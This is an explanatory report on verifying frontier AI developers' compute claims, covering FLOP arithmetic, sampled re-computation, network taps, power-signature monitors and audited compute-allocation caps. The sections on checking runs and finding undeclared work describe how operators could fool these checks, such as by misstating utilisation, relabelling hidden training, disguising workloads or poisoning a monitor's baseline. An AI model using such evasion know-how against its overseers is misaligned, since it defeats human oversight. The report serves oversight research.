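# How AI developers adopt compute verification through safety frameworks, security standards, law and their own staff

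## What compute verification is and who would have to adopt it

Compute verification means checking an AI company's claims about its computing against evidence that does not depend solely on the company's word. Such claims include how many AI chips the company uses, how much computation went into training a given model, and what share of the chips served customers last month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of hardware-based controls, assigns the checking to a regulator, treaty body or auditor, who should be able to confirm these claims without necessarily seeing a model's proprietary details. The companies that would have to submit to the checks are mainly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models.

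### The units

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training consists of showing the model data and using arithmetic to adjust those numbers over and over. One arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and "compute" is the amount of this arithmetic. A training run is one training process from start to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) measures its size by the total number of operations the computers execute. That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is given in FLOP per second. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

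Real chips seldom keep up their rated speed, because they wait for data and for one another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which works out how a cloud company could count each customer's usage, therefore includes a correction:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 A100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At 45% utilisation the total is 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An inspector with access to the building could count the chips and the days, but the utilisation figure comes from the operator's own instruments.

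A simpler unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour, however much computation it does. The run above takes 21.6 million chip-hours. Newer chips do more computation per hour than older ones, so a company with both needs conversion rates. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest converting everything to a common unit such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

A workload is any job that runs on the chips, such as a training run, a small experiment, or a period of inference (running a finished model) to answer customers. A workload log records each job's chips, duration, user, model and purpose. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of such a log, the entries range from less than one chip-hour to 96,000.

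Definitions differ on which stages of training count toward a model's compute total. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of data and then refine it. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common kind of refinement, usually added about 1% to the compute when they wrote. They concede that refinements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work, so an auditor has to know which definition a report follows.

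### Measuring, reporting and verifying

A company measures its compute by adding up its own records, and reports it by giving the total to a regulator or the public. Outsiders have only the company's word for that total until someone else verifies it by checking it against other evidence, such as a cloud provider's bills or a re-run of part of the computation.

Measurement is no longer the obstacle for training runs. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al.) asked AI labs to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail and to report whether others could do the same. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that by December 2026 the companies know how much compute trained their models, because they need the figure for regulators, and could publish it the same day. They have not done so for the leading models.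 Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimate the totals from outside, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. If they estimate that a model used 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^26. For about half of the models, mostly frontier ones, they cannot produce an estimate.

Ritchie asks only for publication, which would itself help outsiders work out how much of AI's progress comes from more chips and how much from better methods. That matters for forecasting because chip factories and power grids take years to build and better methods do not. But an error in a published figure, careless or deliberate, could go unnoticed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose through a channel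 that carries penalties for false statements, because they expect a chief executive and board who face liability to check their own numbers hard. They still make a third-party audit a separate step.

Compute verification can test claims other than a FLOP total. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives other examples, such as the claim that certain chips only run finished models and don't train any, or that the model a company uses internally is the same one that passed certain tests. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most to them, because some tools can check only one kind.

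Whatever the claim, the checker has to verify that declared uses of compute ran as recorded and complied with the rules, and to search for undeclared uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Lifland (2026) divides the audit of a single company in much the same way in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals.

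Verification includes a search for undeclared uses, the part that readers of company reports would most easily forget. A company with 100,000 A100s controls 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If its log covers 60 million, and every entry is true, 12 million remain. At 40% utilisation, those would be enough for 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the EU's threshold, so the company has to show that the chips were idle, broken or doing something harmless during those hours. This method, called compute accounting, works only for chips the auditor knows about, so Baker and colleagues add a search for hidden data centres.

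### Why compute, and what it leaves out

AI development also needs data, algorithms and talented people, and a rule could in principle target any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for targeting compute. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can take them back. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them, in large buildings that draw a lot of power. A chip working for one user cannot work for another at the same moment, and whoever holds it can cut a user off. Chips also come in countable units with known specifications, and few firms can make them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry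 and colleagues rate compute "high" for how easily outsiders can detect it, withhold it and count it, and for the concentration of its supply. They rate algorithms "low" on detection and withholding, and "medium" on the rest.

AI chip production is more concentrated than AI chip use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which Epoch labels as tentative, estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that five frontier developers together probably used less than half. If so, even perfect accounts from all five would leave out most of the world's AI chips.

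Verification also focuses on compute because the properties people care about more are harder to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of a model are too weak to prove much about it to another party. Outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much compute is used and how it is divided between training and other uses.

Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk because a small specialised model can be dangerous, a large one can be harmless, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer tests. Baker and colleagues note that proof that a developer kept a training run below some limit doesn't show that the limit was the right one. Similarly, verifying the share of compute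 a company devotes to safety research is not evidence that the research is good.

Verification also carries risks. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial secrets, threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power among them, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from any scheme.

### The parties

The developer making the claim often does not own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The cloud providers have their own billing and allocation records, which an auditor can compare with the developer's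 log. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips, so the equivalent records come from the parent company and are weaker as independent evidence.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers, besides keeping bills, report each customer's total compute twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US agency that enforces export controls. A customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several clouds, so providers would need a way to pool their usage data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before giving the developer access to the chips.

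The checker may be an auditing firm, a nonprofit or a public agency, and its independence is an open question. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The article also describes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The inquiry involved $400,000 worth of AI model usage, which OpenAI paid for.

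A government can receive the reports, write the rules or sign an agreement with the companies. Under a treaty, governments would also be checked themselves, and most early work on verification focused on that case. Brundage and colleagues did address AI labs in 2020, but the detailed designs that followed, such as those by Baker and colleagues and in Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), dealt with how one state could check another. In June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still called the field "treaty-oriented". The audience widened that summer. In July, by the count of IFP, a US policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the means of "pacing" AI, or deliberately delaying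 when AI of a given capability arrives. In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, addressed domestic rules, and in November Lifland, and then Dean and Larsen, published schemes for the companies themselves to carry out. MIRI's *Summary* of its own treaty research says that some of the tools would be overkill for domestic use, because domestic companies tend to be less hostile than rival states and less willing to break the law.

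### Routes and stages

A developer can become subject to a compute verification requirement in several ways. It can write the requirement into its safety framework, the published policy on how it will handle severe risks. It can adopt the requirement as part of a security standard, since some of the hardware that would protect a model from theft could also attest to what the chips are doing. A legislature or regulator can impose it by law. The developer can also accept it in an agreement with government, as AI companies have already done with other safety measures. In September 2026, AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Dean and Larsen propose starting with the safety framework, which a California law, SB 53, already covers, and moving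 as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

Announcements about AI safety often don't make clear how far a measure has progressed, so the rest of this report uses four terms for the stages. A measure is *proposed* when somebody has described it but no developer has committed to it. Lifland's plan for regular, audited reports on how companies divide their compute was at this stage when it appeared in November 2026.

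A measure is *promised* when a developer has publicly committed to it but has not yet done it. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It covers model safety and includes no check on compute.

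A measure is *practised* when the developer carries it out, whether or not the developer ever promised to. Measuring training compute for regulators is one example.

The last stage, *checked by outsiders*, requires that an independent party has tested the developer's own records and reached a finding. Hiring an auditor is not enough, and neither are trials of the tools. Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs recorded work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test bed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Such trials can show whether a method would catch a false record, but they do not test frontier developers' own records.

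## How a declared training run is checked

When a developer declares a training run, it gives the auditor the size of the model, the amount of training data, the number and type of chips, and the dates. Anyone can calculate the total FLOP from the model size and the data, and again from the chips and the time. Comparing the two totals takes almost no effort, so most of the work is checking whether the declared figures are true.

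### Two counts of one run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a sum, so one pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, the computers then make a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about 4 more. That gives the formula:

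training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the EU's threshold.

The hardware formula should give the same answer. Suppose the developer used 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, and kept them at 40% utilisation for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds:

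50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.05 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The model-based formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the auditor should count only these active parameters. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate training text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating 10^13 tokens would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the dense example.

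If the two counts agree, the declared numbers are consistent. A developer that hid a fifth of its training data would also have to understate the number of chips, the length of the run or the utilisation to keep the counts in agreement. Utilisation is easy to misstate. For example, a developer that trained on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens at 50% utilisation, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, could declare 2 × 10^13 tokens and 40% utilisation. The counts would still agree, but both would be a fifth too low.

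The check can also be circular. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the model-based count by what the chips could have done at peak speed. An auditor who puts that figure into the hardware formula gets the model-based count back, so the comparison is useful only if the auditor estimates utilisation separately. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems. The task is to take a workload and the specifications of a cluster (a group of linked chips) and estimate the best utilisation the cluster could reach and the power it would draw.

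Even if the figures for this run are true, the auditor can't use them to learn about other runs on other chips, or to confirm that the model the developer shows them came from this run.

### Committing to a record

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, was an early plan for going beyond the declared numbers. It proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the parameters) held in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights, and inspectors would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Several later designs keep this outline but give more of the work to devices outside the chips.

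A check of the example run would begin with an inventory, in which the developer lists its chips by type, serial number and location. The auditor compares the list with purchase records and cloud bills and counts some of the chips in person. The list must include at least 50,000 chips of the declared speed, in a cluster that could have trained one model. The list also sets the total chip-hours the developer must explain at the end.

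The auditor then turns to the workload log. An entry for a training run can be checked only if it has enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record: the versions of the data and code, the main settings and random seeds, the type of chip and its software, the start and end times, and a hash of the finished model. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is infeasible. The developer signs the record and ties it to the model's hash, so an auditor can confirm that the record belongs to this model, though what it says about the training run could still be false.

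The developer commits to its work during the run, which makes false records harder to keep up. At regular intervals, it saves the weights and the other numbers that the training program needs to continue, and immediately gives the auditor a hash of this saved state. The auditor can learn nothing useful about the weights from the hash, but the developer cannot later swap in a different state without changing the hash. A technique called a Merkle tree combines thousands of hashes into one, so the commitment can be very short.

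The auditor waits until after the commitment to choose, at random, which parts of the run to examine, because a developer that knew the choice in advance would only need to be honest about those parts.

### Re-running a sample

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, sets out the re-computation step by step. The auditor draws some segments of the run, each a fixed number of training steps long. For each one the developer hands over the saved state at the start, the list of data used and the weights at the end, and the auditor checks these against the commitment. The auditor then repeats the training steps from the saved state and compares the resulting weights with the declared ones:

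error = distance between re-run and declared end weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the re-run

If the largest error in the sample is below a set tolerance, the run passes.

A modest sample can give strong assurance. If 1% of the log's entries are false, and re-computation exposes any false entry the auditor draws, 300 random draws will catch at least one with a probability of about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). For a large log, this probability hardly depends on the number of entries, but it depends heavily on the share that are false. At 0.1%, the same assurance takes about 3,000 draws, and a single false entry among a million would almost certainly escape a sample of that size. Since entries differ greatly in size, an auditor should draw them in proportion to their chip-hours. Otherwise a developer could hide all its false statements in a few very large jobs.

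For the 70-day run, which used 84 million chip-hours, the compute and storage needed for the check depend on how often the developer saves the run's state. Saving every ten minutes divides the run into 10,080 segments, and re-running 300 of them takes 2.5 million chip-hours, or 3% of the original compute. With a common training method, each saved state takes up about 12 terabytes, so the developer would have to store about 120 petabytes. Saving once an hour reduces storage to 20 petabytes, but re-running 300 segments then takes 18% of the original compute.

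Researchers are looking for ways around this trade-off. A system called AFTUNE stores fewer states and reconstructs the missing ones from earlier ones, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of fine-tuning audits. *ReplayAudit* also studies whether sealed records of how much the model's error and weights changed can help the auditor choose which intervals to replay. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that an auditor could check with much less work than repeating the run, although the work still grows in proportion to the run's length.

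The weak point of the arithmetic is its assumption that re-computation exposes every false entry. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change from run to run. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct computation may therefore fail to match bit for bit when repeated. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between the hashes of two training runs "proves nothing".

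The check therefore allows a tolerance. In *SciCheck*, the verifier re-runs parts of an honest run of their own and sets the limit somewhat above the largest error found. If the limit is so loose that half of all false entries pass, the chance that 300 samples catch one drops from 95% to 78%. If it is so tight that one honest segment in a thousand fails, an honest developer has about a 26% chance of at least one false accusation. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, about chains of AI steps whose outputs naturally vary. Its method fixes the threshold when the commitment is made, so neither side can adjust it after seeing the results.

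Exact reproduction would remove the need for a tolerance, and it now looks practical for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs from Nvidia chips can be reproduced to the last bit without slowing the system down, if the software avoids one class of operation and the developer records certain details. These include the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the work was divided among chips. A verifier would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors (CPUs) to check enough samples, however many answers the developer's system produces.

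Re-computation also means someone has to handle the developer's weights, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI's design, puts the re-runs in a sealed environment that releases only a statement in a format agreed beforehand. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, apart from simple analog parts that both can inspect. A company and its auditor might accept a weaker check, such as a supervised re-run on the company's own chips, but then the auditor has to trust those chips.

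### Evidence the developer did not write

The checks so far all start from the developer's own log. An auditor can also collect evidence directly from the data centre, for example with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps to any existing AI data centre, either where it connects to the outside world or on its internal links. The tap can store a hash of each packet instead of all the data. When the auditor later re-runs a declared job, it should produce packets with the same hashes. Packets that belong to no declared job are a sign of undeclared work.

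*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It describes taps on the internal network as an additional defence, because they can record what taps at the boundary miss, such as the numbers that chips exchange during a computation.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether the hashing can keep up with a link carrying 400 gigabits (roughly 50 gigabytes) per second, which at the smallest packet size means up to 595 million packets every second. At that rate, a log of 64-bit hashes would contain its first accidental match after about nine seconds, so Amodo requires at least 128 bits. Using either of two fast hashing methods, a 32-core server kept pace with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with the smallest packets. A specialised Nvidia network processor levelled off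 at 162 gigabits per second. Hashing traffic on servers would need roughly one server for every link, and the fastest data-centre links now being installed run at 1.6 terabits per second, four times the speed Amodo targeted.

In attestation, another source of evidence, the chip signs a statement about what it is or what software it is running, using a key that the operator should be unable to extract. Attestation works with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses such an environment to repeat computations. In its method, matching hashes confirm that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, and matching numbers confirm that the computation was correct.

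AI services had made only limited use of attested inference by September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found that the main Google and Amazon services for running AI models did not offer it to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any use of it. The survey still rates the method "near-term" because the hardware it needs is in production and companies could comply with a mandate within two to three years.

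With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by its gradients (the adjustments computed at each step), calls attestation "important but incomplete", because AI workloads in protected hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internals or its host computer. Cryptographic proofs would avoid relying on the hardware and its manufacturer, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a response came from a particular model. *OVIG* judges such proofs still too resource-intensive for routine training of large models.

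### Looking for undeclared work

If the example run passes every test, the auditor has good evidence that the developer carried out the training it declared, but no evidence that this was the only training it did. Re-computation tests only samples from the log, so it never tests a run that is missing from the log.

Compute accounting, which reconciles the log with the inventory, closes this gap only if the log gives the true purpose of each job. A developer could log hidden training as, for example, idle time or serving customers, and the hours would still add up. The auditor then needs a way to tell what kind of work a chip is doing.

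Power use is one such signal, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to use physical signals. A verifier can train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden work, or record the signatures of permitted work on the operator's chips and investigate anything that doesn't match. Classifiers work well when operators are honest, but less well when operators disguise their work. In one study, a classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but its detection rate fell to 43% against one form of disguise absent from its training data.

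*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature method on an Nvidia H200 chip hosted by Amodo. A probe clamped around a supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current, and Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current from idle time and inference. When the experiment included training that an operator had disguised in five ways, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

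The result depends on what the baseline recordings contain. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. Including training in the baseline is more dangerous because the fault is harder to notice. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no false alarms. A trial with openly run training did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still flagged that training. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the baseline recording.

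The experiment's conditions were also far from those of a frontier data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the one in the example, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, but uses artificial power data because real measurements were not available.

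These checks don't cover chips missing from the inventory. To find those, an auditor has to rely on sales records, cloud companies, satellite images and people who know about them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China under which the US would be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites it can audit, leaving up to 1.5% elsewhere.

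Each kind of evidence can fail, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own, for everything from declared runs to hidden data centres.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of activity that the chips themselves produce | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
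| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar measurements, combined with re-computation | Needs sensors and separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
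| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | Third parties can hardly check it |

The framework is meant for rival states and for computations that use thousands of chips over several months. A domestic auditor would lack an intelligence service but have stronger legal access to records and staff. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need little preparation.

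### How ready the tools are

By late 2026 the individual parts existed as prototypes, and their developers were beginning to combine them. Amodo's pilot system joins network taps to DiFR, a method that compares recorded model outputs with re-computed ones while allowing for harmless numerical differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis, tap design, and memory wipes, which would show that a chip is not holding undeclared data. The field was still small. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May to discuss how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, drew just over 100 researchers and engineers.

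*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the remaining work will take one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 review by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, finds that the tools are not ready to deploy. According to the review, a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stay off.

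AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that verification can begin with existing technology. It proposes putting human inspectors inside the companies, with read-only access to work logs, code, internal messages and data on chip use. An auditor of a single company could do much the same. But the inspectors would see a lot of confidential information that has nothing to do with compute. Technical tools are worth building largely because they could let a verifier answer a narrow question without seeing everything else.

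### Inference first, or training as well

Researchers also disagree about whether to develop inference-only verification or training verification first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines both. Inference-only verification establishes that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, so it suits an agreement to pause training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is harder, but it lets some training continue. Lui reports that interest in starting with inference-only verification is growing, and that AI 2040, the project behind Plan A, explicitly recommends this order.

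Inference is easier to verify than training. The model does not change during inference, so a verifier can reproduce an answer from one set of approved weights and a short input. To repeat a training step, the verifier needs the full saved state at that moment, which in the example is 12 terabytes. Inference can also tolerate restrictions that would cripple training. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while an answer to a customer is only a little text. Scher and Thiergart examine one restriction that uses this difference, a limit on the speed of the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and re-computing outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the data leaving the chips could carry hidden content. Its author guesses that either measure would make training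 infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding ways around them would take at least a year. That estimate assumes that AI will not rapidly speed up research, but supporters of pacing worry that it will.

Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not call it useless. The warning applies especially to checks that a single company might adopt, because a frontier developer that is still training models cannot show how large a training run was by proving that other chips were serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the work consists of a model generating answers. On the chip, this is ordinary inference, even when the answers will train the next model. Inference checks could still make the problem much smaller. If a developer could prove what its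 serving chips were doing, an auditor could concentrate the more demanding re-computation on the rest. But an auditor can verify a claim such as "this model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train" only by checking the training.

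## Disclosing how a company divides its compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier developers report how they use all of their compute, not only single training runs. About every two weeks, a company would publish the shares that went to serving customers, to capabilities research (work meant to make models more capable) and to other uses, and an outside auditor would check them. The group calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure. Lifland made the case for it, and a week later Dean and Larsen explained how a company could carry it out. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

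### From the log to the published shares

The company first builds a workload log that covers every chip-hour it uses. Dean and Larsen sort the entries into four types: research and development (R&D), external inference for customers, internal inference for the company itself, and monitoring, in which one model checks the work of others. Every entry lists the job's chips, time and user. R&D entries also list the code and datasets, while inference and monitoring entries list the model and the number of tokens.

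Some fields link one job to another. If an AI agent started an R&D job, the entry names the agent and lists any further jobs or agents that the job started. An entry for internal inference points to any research jobs that the model launched. Without these links, an agent designing experiments overnight might look like an ordinary chat session. Inference entries also record whether the output feeds into training. They include the transcript unless the user has a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the company keeps no copy of the text and an auditor has less evidence to check.

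Next, the company converts the hours on its different chips to a common unit, and the conversion rates affect the result. Suppose a company runs 50,000 older chips for customers and 50,000 newer ones for research, all of them day and night. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 67% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 75%. A company with a limit on research's share would prefer the lower rate, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the rates it used.

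AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports this work. The company also estimates its idle compute, which consists of spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

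Besides the shares and the conversion rates, the published report would describe the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. The auditor would check the report using the methods in the previous section. Lifland would prefer the auditor to have government support.

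### Moving compute away from capabilities research

The disclosure alone does not oblige a company to change anything. Dean and Larsen's second step is a limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They illustrate it with an invented company, before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
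| **Total that counts as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers, so the company could earn revenue from it. Safeguards and non-capabilities research each get almost three times as much compute as before.

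The "after" column shows only one possible setting. Dean and Larsen estimate the effect of a stricter limit, a 15% cap starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposed international agreement, Plan S.

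Simple arithmetic gives a delay of similar length. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If a company's compute grew at Anthropic's rate, 15% of it would equal the original 66% after about 13 months, or after about 16 months at OpenAI's rate. The calculation is crude because it treats growth in spending as growth in computation and leaves out AI's own contribution to research. But it shows that any fixed percentage permits more capabilities research as the company grows.

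How much a cap would slow research depends on how far research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Here software progress means better algorithms and training methods, and labour includes work done by AI. If R&D compute fell from 66% of the total to 15% and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 51% of its former speed (0.227^0.45). Labour might fall too, because AI systems that do research also need chips.

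Tadepalli applies the model to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. But a company has a reason to buy its researchers more compute when they become more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and concludes that this makes rules that restrict R&D compute look better.

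One economic model suggests that extra safety research may not require cutting capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe but faces limits on how much it can reduce service to customers and how long it can delay each new capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Dean and Larsen's example instead gives customers far more compute than before. The two differ largely because Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for every capability, while Dean and Larsen want the delay for its own sake. A regulator following either approach would need to know how the company actually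 divides its compute.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They describe seven kinds of attack, most of them on the log. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% despite that incentive.

Their summary of the auditing measures leaves out what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a lot for a 15% cap. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21% for capabilities research, which is 40% more than the cap allows. To be sure of compliance, an auditor would have to require a reported share of no more than 9%. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%, and the error would hardly matter.

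A regulator should plan for the larger error, because the report covers all of the company's compute and the company can take hidden or mislabelled hours from any part of it. For the company with 100,000 A100 chips in the first section, 6% of all compute is 4.3 million chip-hours every 30 days. By the arithmetic above, with fourfold annual growth, a true share of 21% rather than 15% would cut the delay from about 13 months to 10. The cap would still slow the company down considerably, but an honest competitor at 15% would fall behind one that used the full margin of error.

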